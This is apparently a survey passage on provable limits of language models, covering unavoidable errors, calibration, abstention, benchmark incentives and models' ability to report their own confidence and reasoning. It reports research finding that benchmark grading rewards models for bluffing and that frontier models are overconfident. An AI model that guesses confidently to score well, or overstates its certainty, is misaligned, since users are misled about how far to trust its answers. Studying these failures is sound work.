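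In one example, a patient called Jen needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time, and two treatments are available, with dose rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The solution is to use only the faster one. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, Jen needs two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any division between the two is correct.

This is easy when the rates are written as fractions. When they are given as programs, the AI can compare any number of digits, but if all of those digits agree, it can't tell whether the rates are equal or differ further on. An AI that always answers must stop comparing at some point and choose an answer.

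An adversary can exploit this by giving the AI a question that contains the AI's own code. In a simplified version, the programs for the two rates keep outputting 1/2 while they simulate the AI on this same question. Once the simulated AI answers, the programs make one rate very slightly larger so that the answer is wrong. For instance, if the AI chose two seconds of the first treatment, the programs make the second treatment faster.

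Bastounis and colleagues divide their results into five parts, which they call CRP I to V:

1. If each problem comes in only one form of words, some AI always answers correctly. The collection contains only one tie, so this AI can store the answer for that one sentence and compare digits for all the others until they differ.
2. An AI that always answers and accepts every form of words is wrong infinitely often.
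3. Determining whether that AI was wrong is strictly harder than solving the original problems. A checker that uses randomness can't be right with probability above one half on every input.
4. For some questions, an AI can give the correct answer but no AI can prove that it is correct.
5. An AI that may say "I don't know" can avoid all errors. It compares digits for a set number of minutes, answers if the rates differ, and otherwise gives up.

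The tie explains the third result, which sounds paradoxical. Suppose the checker knows that "two seconds of the first treatment" is correct, and the AI has answered "two seconds of the second". Both answers can be right only if the rates are exactly equal, which the checker cannot confirm from any finite number of digits.

Bastounis and colleagues describe an AI's "I don't know" function, which separates the questions it will eventually answer from those it never will. For the problems with dose rates, no program can compute this function in advance. "I know" is final once the digits differ, but "I don't know" may change if the AI keeps working. So the AI has to try the problem and give up at some point if it has no answer, as people seem to do with hard questions.

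### Does the paradox apply to language models?

The theorem guarantees that an AI will fail on a question roughly as long as its own program, plus at most 3,300 characters if the program is written in MATLAB. A language model's program includes its weights. In a model with 3.2 billion 16-bit weights, these take up about 6.4 billion bytes, while a context window of 256,000 tokens holds roughly a million characters. The question is therefore thousands of times too long for the model to read.

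Bastounis and colleagues reply that the bound is only an upper limit, so an AI may fail on much shorter questions, and that the adversary needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic. Nobody knows how to isolate that part of a language model's weights, but it could be short in a system that uses a calculator for arithmetic. They also argue that a truly general AI couldn't restrict the length of its input, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of "00…01" however long it was, and an AI that imitates people must be able to do the same. That argument is about an idealised machine, as no actual person could scroll through 10^20 digits.

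A simpler example does defeat every real model that always answers. The model's response has a maximum length, so it can't distinguish two rates that agree for more digits than it can examine, and the adversary can choose such rates without the model's code. But any calculator has the same limit, and the mistake would be harmless. If the rates are 1/2 and 1/2 + δ, choosing the slower one adds only about 4δ seconds to a two-second treatment, which no clock could detect when δ is 10^-100.

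The paper gives examples where ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solved one of these problems, got another wrong, and failed to judge a suggested answer. Those questions fit in a chat window, so they were far shorter than the ones on which the theorem guarantees failure. The failures were probably due to ordinary weaknesses of 2024 chatbots rather than the limit in the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues use "almost sure" to mean being right with probability above one half on *every* input, including the adversary's. A model can fail this standard and still be well calibrated, for example by being right on 95% of the answers to which it gives 95% confidence. They use "explaining" an answer to mean proving it, but a model that can't prove its answer may still be able to report truthfully how it reached that answer.

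The value of giving up does carry over. A model that must always answer will sometimes be wrong, but one that may say "I don't know" after a reasonable effort can avoid this. A language model can produce those words as easily as any others, but training may not encourage it to, since many tests reward guessing.

### Hierarchies of inevitable error

Later papers combine several limits into one scheme. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) describes three levels at which errors are inevitable.

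At the first level, they repeat the diagonal argument for models that output probabilities. For each model, they pick one question and declare every answer correct except the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. That probability is at least 1 divided by the number of possible answers. If the possible answers are all texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the guaranteed minimum chance of an error on that single question is about one in 10^47.

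The second level concerns problems that no program can solve. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Shi and colleagues show that any model must therefore fail on infinitely many programs. If it made only finitely many mistakes, someone could add a table of corrections and solve Turing's problem. This argument is correct, and it applies to every debugging tool as well. But Shi and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, even though "I can't tell whether this stops" may be true and useful.

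At the third level the limit is storage, and it applies to models of realistic size. A model with 3.2 billion weights of 16 bits each can hold at most about 51 billion bits. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people take about 68 billion, and no training method could make the model store them all. A larger model or a database would solve this problem.

Shi and colleagues then prove that a model can escape these limits by consulting an oracle, which they present as a theory of retrieval, the practice of letting a model look things up before it answers. They define the truth as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that copies the oracle can't be wrong, but real databases can contain errors. In their own experiment with invented scientific facts, a 7-billion-parameter model with retrieval was about 98.6% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 76.5% when they corrupted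 15% of the data. A version that had also learned frequently used facts through further training scored 92.3% on the corrupted data.

They also claim that a chain of thought can't take a model beyond its existing computational class. This is true in their theory, which already gives the model all the powers of a Turing machine. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the unqualified claim is wrong for an actual transformer.

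They propose that a system should assess how hard a question is and abstain if the question is beyond its abilities. Bastounis and colleagues' result suggests that no system could do this perfectly in advance. A system would have to try some questions first and stop when it ran out of time.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present the same three levels and add a limit on learning from examples. Their proof that each model errs infinitely often is flawed. They assign question k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one question on which it must fail. Their conclusion is still correct, since Xu and colleagues' construction proves it.

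The limit on learning concerns m unrelated yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of a million people owns a car. The facts share no pattern, so the model has to learn each one separately. Mohsin and colleagues state that reaching an error rate of ε with confidence 1 − δ requires on the order of (m/ε²)·log(m/δ) examples. The factor 1/ε² makes sense if the data contain random errors that the learner has to average out. If every example is correct and all the facts are equally common, m·ln(m/δ) examples are enough to see every fact. A million facts at 95% confidence would take about 17 million examples.

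Rare facts are a more serious problem than either formula suggests, because some facts appear in real data thousands of times and others once or never. A model can't learn a fact that its training data don't contain or imply, however many layers it has.

### The limits by source

The table groups the limits by what causes them. "Any machine" means that the limit also applies to ordinary software.

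| Source of the limit | Result | What must happen | What can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: number of layers | One pass stays within TC0 | On tasks outside TC0, an immediate answer is wrong for some long inputs | Written steps, or more layers |
| Architecture: number of weights | The storage limit in Shi and colleagues and Mohsin and colleagues | The model can't hold every arbitrary fact | A larger model, a database, or "I don't know" |
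| Computability with a time limit: any machine | The corrected version of Sikka and Sikka's theorem | For any polynomial cap on tokens, some solvable problem needs more | A higher cap for that problem |
| Computability: any machine | Xu and colleagues' diagonal argument | For each model, some possible truth makes it wrong infinitely often | Nothing in every possible world, but errors can be extremely rare in the actual one |
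| Computability: any machine | Turing's halting problem | The model gives a wrong answer or none for infinitely many programs | "I can't tell" avoids the wrong answers |
| Computability: any machine | Bastounis and colleagues' paradox | An AI that always answers errs on some numbers given as programs | Trying for a set time, then "I don't know" |
| Data | The open-world argument, and Mohsin and colleagues' limit on learning | The model lacks facts that its training data don't contain or imply | New data, looking things up, or "I don't know" |

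## Can a model of limited power state its uncertainty correctly?

A model can avoid many otherwise inevitable errors by saying "I don't know", but only if it says so at the right times. Users often need a more precise statement of confidence, such as "70% sure". The usual standard for such numbers is calibration, which a model can achieve with almost no computation. Sharpness takes more computation, because the model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to give them different confidence levels.

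### Calibration is cheap and sharpness is costly

Suppose the answer is yes for half of a long list of yes-or-no questions. A model that can't decide any of them and assigns each a 50% probability of yes is perfectly calibrated, but its output gives the user no information about which answers are yes. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate the yes answers from the no answers. It is the squared gap between the assigned probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. Assigning 50% to every question scores 0.25.

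A second model decides 60% of the questions with certainty and assigns a probability of 50% on the rest. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. To get this score, it must distinguish the questions it can decide from those it can't. If it guessed on the rest and couldn't distinguish those guesses from its other answers, it would be right 80% of the time and could do no better than assign 80% confidence to every answer.

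| What the model does | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Decides nothing, always says 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Decides 60%, guesses the rest, always says 100% | No | 0.20 |
| Decides 60%, guesses the rest, always says 80% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Decides 60%, recognises which, says 50% on the rest | Yes | 0.10 |

In general, suppose that a share p of the answers to which a model gives confidence c are right. Their average Brier score is

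(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures miscalibration, and the model can remove it by reporting a different number. The second term is small only if p is close to 0 or 1. To shrink it, the model has to get more answers right or better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Even where a single pass can hardly beat guessing at the shell game with 60 permutations (unless TC0 = NC1), it can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of the 60 possible final arrangements a probability of 1 in 60. The limit on expressivity restricts how sharp the model's predictions can be, but doesn't stop them from being calibrated.

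Calibration takes some knowledge. If 90% of the answers on the first list were yes, a model that said 50% would be miscalibrated, and it could learn the right figure only from data. Recognising which questions it can decide may be even harder, and no program can do this in advance for Bastounis and colleagues' "I don't know" function.

### Good numbers and good rankings

Two other measures separate the parts that the Brier score combines. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the confidences carry no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer received a higher confidence than every wrong one.

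A model can be well calibrated overall and still fail to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. One method gave a 30-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.023, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. The model solved 82.8% of the problems. If it had stated 82.8% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.142, almost the same as the measured 0.143.

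In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, give a probability for each, and then try them all. After the researchers removed unclear entries and problems that were already solved, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Its forecasts still helped to separate the problems it resolved from those it didn't (AUROC 0.714). It resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

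Most of that error came from poor calibration. Always forecasting 10.3% would have scored about 0.093. Replacing each forecast with the success rate for its ten-point band would, in hindsight, have scored about 0.083, so the ranking was worth only about 0.01. The ranking is also uncertain because it depends on nine successes, some of which share one argument. Selecting problems with high forecasts probably made the overconfidence look worse, since many of those forecasts would have been too high by mistake.

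### Confidence that a model never states

A model's answers can show how uncertain it is even if it never states a number. If someone asks it the same question 50 times, and the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the answers will vary. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model is in this sense 70% confident in Paris. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies when this kind of confidence is calibrated.

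Their definition starts with a function B that sorts texts by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into the same class. For a question x, the probability of class k is the total probability of all the texts in it:

π(k) = sum of p(z | x) over all texts z with B(z) = k

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its semantic confidence is that probability. A model is semantically calibrated if its answers are correct 70% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise for every other value.

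It isn't obvious that any model should be calibrated over meanings. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. This training minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text, and doesn't reward calibration over meanings.

### Why next-token training can produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a miscalibrated model would be leaving an easy improvement unused. Suppose that on some group of questions its confidence is c and its accuracy is a. Multiply the probability of every text in the top class by e^τ, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. The average loss on those questions changes by

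ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

This expression is zero at τ = 0, where its slope is c − a, and it curves upwards everywhere. So a small step in the right direction lowers the loss whenever confidence differs from accuracy, and no value of τ lowers it when they are equal. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best step brings its confidence down to 60% and cuts the loss by about 0.023 per question.

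The general theorem covers any way of sorting texts into classes. A model is perfectly calibrated over those classes if and only if no adjustment of this form, with τ depending on the confidence, lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues use the term "local loss optimality" to mean that no such adjustment lowers the loss.

Applying this to real models requires assuming that pretraining finds every such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Researchers have proved only weaker versions of this assumption. It is fairly modest, though, because a model can satisfy it without being the best possible.

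### The shallow circuit and what it needs to know

An adjustment to whole answers may not be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, the model has to change the probability of its very first token. The rule for doing so is simple. For each possible next token, let g be the chance that the model's answer will end up in the top class if it writes that token. The token's new probability is proportional to

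(old probability) × (1 − g + g·e^τ)

After the question about France, the adjustment changes the probability of "Paris" a lot, because writing "Paris" nearly settles the answer. It changes the probability of "The" less, because more answers could still follow.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that an arithmetic circuit of constant depth can make this adjustment, so it requires almost no extra depth. The circuit's width is proportional to the number of classes, and its inputs are the model's original token probabilities, the model's confidence before it started writing, and the values of g. The difficult part is computing g, which is a forecast of what the model will say.

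Their main prediction is therefore that a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This is a limited form of introspection, since the model has to predict its answers but not whether they are correct, so researchers can test the condition without an answer key.

The theorems do not fully prove the prediction. The circuit result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on, for example, a test built from popular misconceptions.

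### More than 650 evaluations

The researchers tested the theory with more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where text matching wasn't enough.

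The theory led them to three predictions:

- **Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.** Nearly all of them were, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy.
- **Training on preferences or rewards can break calibration.** It no longer minimises cross-entropy, so the argument no longer applies. Many models with such training were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.
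- **A chain of thought can break calibration.** Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once became miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

The result for small models is what we would expect if calibration requires little computation. A weak model spreads its answers over more possibilities, so its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

In a comparison of three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made calibration much worse. All three versions have the same architecture, so limited expressivity can't explain the difference.

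### When the model has to predict its own reasoning

The result for chains of thought is the closest link between the limits on one pass and a model's uncertainty. For a short factual answer, the first pass probably determines most of what the model will say. The outcome of a long chain is harder to predict because of the same extra serial steps that make the chain useful. Suppose a model solves the shell game by writing down every arrangement. To predict its final answer before it starts, it would have to solve the game in one pass, which it can't do at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

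Such a model can still be calibrated. If its chain always solves the game, it gives the same correct answer every time, so it is perfectly calibrated even though one pass can't predict the answer. When the condition fails, the theory no longer gives a reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained each to output, straight from a GSM8K question, the distribution of answers that the original model would eventually give. Models that learned this well also tended to be well calibrated. The largest errors on both measures occurred when models used chains of thought and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The results support the theory but don't settle it, because they consist of only 15 data points from one model family and one dataset.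 GSM8K problems also take only a few steps, so a model that fails to predict the outcome may do so because the prediction is hard to learn, rather than because the model lacks the depth to compute it.

Surprisingly, the base models' chains were underconfident. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time. About 66% of its chains reach the right answer, while the rest make different mistakes and end in different numbers. In 50 samples, about 33 agree on the right answer, and no other answer is nearly as common. The most common answer is almost always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 66%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K.

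The model could lower its loss by shifting probability towards the most common answer, but it would have to identify that answer while still writing the early steps. The figure of 66% is correct for a user who reads only one chain, because it is the chance that a single chain is right. It is too low only as an estimate of the chance that the most common answer is right.

### Why guessing pays

A model with a well-calibrated distribution of answers may still output falsehoods without any hedge. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which is calibrated. The software then picks one date, which is almost certainly wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that for facts with no pattern, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once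 in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this, because a guess never scores below an abstention. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a falsehood. They conclude that developers who tune models to do well on such tests are teaching them to bluff. That is plausible, though their survey doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from this.

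Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs w points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p)w

This is above zero exactly when p > w/(1 + w). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the examiner sets t = w/(1 + w), which gives

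w = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but that would put the threshold at about 67%.) A model that follows the rule never has to state its confidence as a number. An examiner can vary the threshold t and check whether the model answers only the questions it is likely enough to get right.

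### Do models follow a stated threshold?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested an equivalent rule, which pays t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main test used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. An instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the payoff.

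Moon then removed the need to estimate anything by showing a model its own candidate answer, giving it the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to submit it under the stated rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Comparing two whole numbers is in AC0, so a lack of layers does not explain this failure.

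Moon reports that when Kalai's group tried the rule on four larger, frontier models, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they scored below a model that always abstains. Under this rule, that means the share of their answers that were right was below the threshold.

A simple program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had models estimate how likely their answers were to be true, then corrected the estimates using questions with known answers. The program submitted only answers whose corrected estimates were above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never produce more answers. But the correction didn't transfer reliably. When calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than simply telling the model to answer or abstain.

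### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's stated confidence should be more accurate after it has worked through a problem, since it has then done the computation that it couldn't do in advance. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it with a chain of thought, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right.

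| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
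| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Claude's results on mathematics fit the theory best. Its confidence before solving a problem gave no information about whether it would get the answer right, but its confidence afterwards was quite informative. However, GPT-5.4 could rank mathematics problems fairly well by its chance of success before solving them. Claude's calibration on logic puzzles got worse after it solved them, so more computation doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

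Lack of knowledge also affects how well a model states its uncertainty. Translating the questions into Marathi largely preserved the pattern of calibration, but confidence was much less reliable on 201 new questions about local Marathi news.

A second study, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), compared the confidence that five open models stated with the information in their internal vectors. It used a probe, here a weighted sum trained to predict from a model's vectors whether its answer was correct. After the model had answered, the probe was better than the stated confidence at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC higher by 0.10 on facts, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. The probe was also better calibrated, partly because training on known answers corrects its numbers. The better ranking matters more, because it means that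 the vectors held information that the stated confidence did not reflect.

Kale also trained a predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the vectors available before the model answered. Kale reports that this recovered 66% of the gap in AUROC on factual questions but only 32% on mathematics, as one would expect if a model can't predict its own calculations. But the average scores in the same table imply about 58% and 53%, so the difference may be much smaller.

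Current models tend to be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of frontier models' question answering, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stayed about the same at high effort. A lower Brier score doesn't by itself show better calibration, because the score also falls when a model gets more answers right. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50% confidence.

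### Training that restores calibration

Reinforcement learning that pays only for right answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty equal to the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence c, its expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The best choice of c is p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage this, because a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination and also draws on confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

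Finlay and colleagues ask the model for its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers, and train each number towards a different target. The first target is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed. The second is 1 if this particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using the confidence stated after the answer when a method asks for both.

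| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond learning the output format | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| Reward for right answers only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| Same, with a Brier penalty after answering | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 |
| Confidence before and after, with separate targets | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 |

With a reward for right answers only, the model's ECE was 0.211. That is exactly what a model with 78.9% accuracy would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. Changing the reward fixed most of this at almost no cost in accuracy and without changing the architecture, so the fault lay in the incentives. (The researchers chose which stage of training to report using the same test problems, which probably flatters the calibrated versions somewhat.)

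Other training experiments support the same conclusion. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training made most of a model's errors low-confidence and cut the rate of confident errors by more than a factor of ten. Its analysis of the model's internal vectors suggests that the uncertainty signal was present before this training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards answers for consistency in meaning as well as correctness, rather than training the model to state a confidence number. This changes the distribution that Nakkiran and colleagues measure.

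Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was right about 5% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.789 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 0.296 after their training. Stating 5% confidence every time would have brought the error close to zero, but the model had trained only on mathematics problems and could not have learned that figure.

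## Can a model report truthfully what it believes and how it reasoned?

A model reports on itself when it states its confidence or explains what it believes or how it reached an answer. Such a report can be right by luck, or because the model has learned general facts about language models. To be reliable, the report has to be based on the computation it describes, and a transformer's design restricts how the model can use that computation in a report.

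### What a later token can read

Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so a layer at a new token can read only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposed a design in which every layer can read what all layers computed at earlier tokens.

Suppose an 80-layer model works out a result in layer 60 while it reads a question. When it later writes an explanation, only layers 61 to 80 can read that result directly. A result from layer 80 can reach later tokens only through the token the model writes, which carries just a few bits.

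A model therefore has the most trouble reporting results that its upper layers produce and that need much more processing before it can put them into words. A complete account of even one pass would be impractically long. GPT-3 computes 96 vectors of 12,288 numbers for each token. At 16 bits a number, that is about 19 million bits, which would take more than a million tokens to write down.

A model can still report much of what it computes. Most of the model's layers come after layer 10, so they can use a result computed there. If a result from a late layer only needs to be named, the remaining layers can turn it into a word, which every layer can then read. The model can also repeat a calculation while explaining it, though it may not do it the same way the second time.

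The restriction affects trained models. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, such as what John's mother does for a living. Models sometimes failed because they completed the first step too late for the remaining layers to do the second. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. Tirosh and colleagues built a transformer that feeds its output probabilities back to the bottom layer. With two layers, it tracked 12 shuffles of five cups perfectly, while an ordinary two-layer model with eight times as much training did no better than chance.

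### The self-prediction paradox

A different argument seems to rule out perfect self-knowledge for any system. Suppose someone tells a model to predict whether its next word will be "yes" or "no", and then to say the opposite of what it predicted. If it predicts "yes" and follows the instruction, it says "no", so its prediction is wrong, and the same happens in reverse if it predicts "no". More layers wouldn't help, and a person given the same instruction would have the same problem.

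Xu and colleagues used the same diagonal argument, and it applies just as narrowly here. The contradiction arises only because the answer depends on the prediction and always differs from it. If the model is told to repeat its prediction instead, every prediction comes true. If it predicts in one conversation and answers in another, where it can't see the prediction, it could be right every time without contradiction. Even in the paradoxical case, the model can truthfully report that it will say the opposite of whatever it predicts.

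Probabilities remove some versions of the paradox. Suppose a model forecasts that it will say "yes" with probability q. If it must say "yes" with probability 1 − q, a forecast of 50% is right. But if it must say "yes" when q is below 50% and "no" otherwise, no forecast is right, because the true probability of "yes" is 100% when q is below 50% and 0% otherwise.

### Predicting one's own answer in a single pass

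Depth limits self-prediction even when there is no paradox. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that deeper fixed-precision transformers can solve problems that shallower ones can't. Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* gives a concrete case. Suppose a prompt contains a series of tables, and the entry the model finds in each table determines where it looks in the next. A model with L layers and modest width can follow a chain of L − 1 tables and give the final entry. Asking it to look up that answer in one more table, without writing the answer down first, makes a chain of L tables. For large enough tables, an L-layer model of feasible width can't follow that chain in one pass.

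So a model may be able to answer a question but unable to compute every function of its answer in the same pass. But the theorem concerns long tables with arbitrary entries. A simple property, such as whether the answer is even, may need no extra layer, because the last step can produce "even" instead of "42". Most answers also probably don't use the model's full depth.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of self-prediction. They showed a model a prompt and asked for a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character, without letting the model reason in writing. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new tasks. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model had learned about itself only from those examples, the second should have predicted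 the first model's behavior equally well.

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions matched its new behavior (35.4%) more often than its old behavior (21.7%), even though that training included no questions about the model itself.

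Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answer internally and then compute the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models couldn't beat a simple baseline when predicting the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. One pass probably can't simulate the many passes that a long answer takes, just as it can't always predict the final answer of a chain of thought. GPT-4o failed to predict even the third word of its answer.

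Length doesn't explain every failure. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers (74.5% against 76.5%). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the evidence mixed, describes another negative result, by Siyuan Song and colleagues in 2025. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

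Training can also teach models to describe their internal vectors. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe which texts activate a given pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 40.1 without training, and a trained Qwen model of the same size scored 70.3. But the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so the advantage over Qwen seems to come from sharing a vector format rather than from a model's access to its own computation. The researchers also fed each pattern in at the bottom of the model, where every layer could process it. In ordinary use, a model can't feed the results of its upper layers back to the bottom in this way.

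### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can also put a known state into a model and ask the model to report it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude models' vectors for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's vectors during a later conversation, a method called concept injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

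Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and the state it describes must causally influence it. That influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

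Injection worked best about two thirds of the way up the model. Injecting at a later layer sometimes made Claude Opus 4.1 notice the concept only after it had begun to write about it. In one answer, it first denied any injection and then wrote "amphitheaters - wait, that's odd". We would expect this from the architecture, because few layers remain above a late injection to turn it into a report. Once the word is in the text, it is available to every layer.

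Several groups have since run versions of the experiment on open models:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored noticing an injection separately from naming it.
- Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the report.
- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept during an early part of the conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model had to find the traces through attention.
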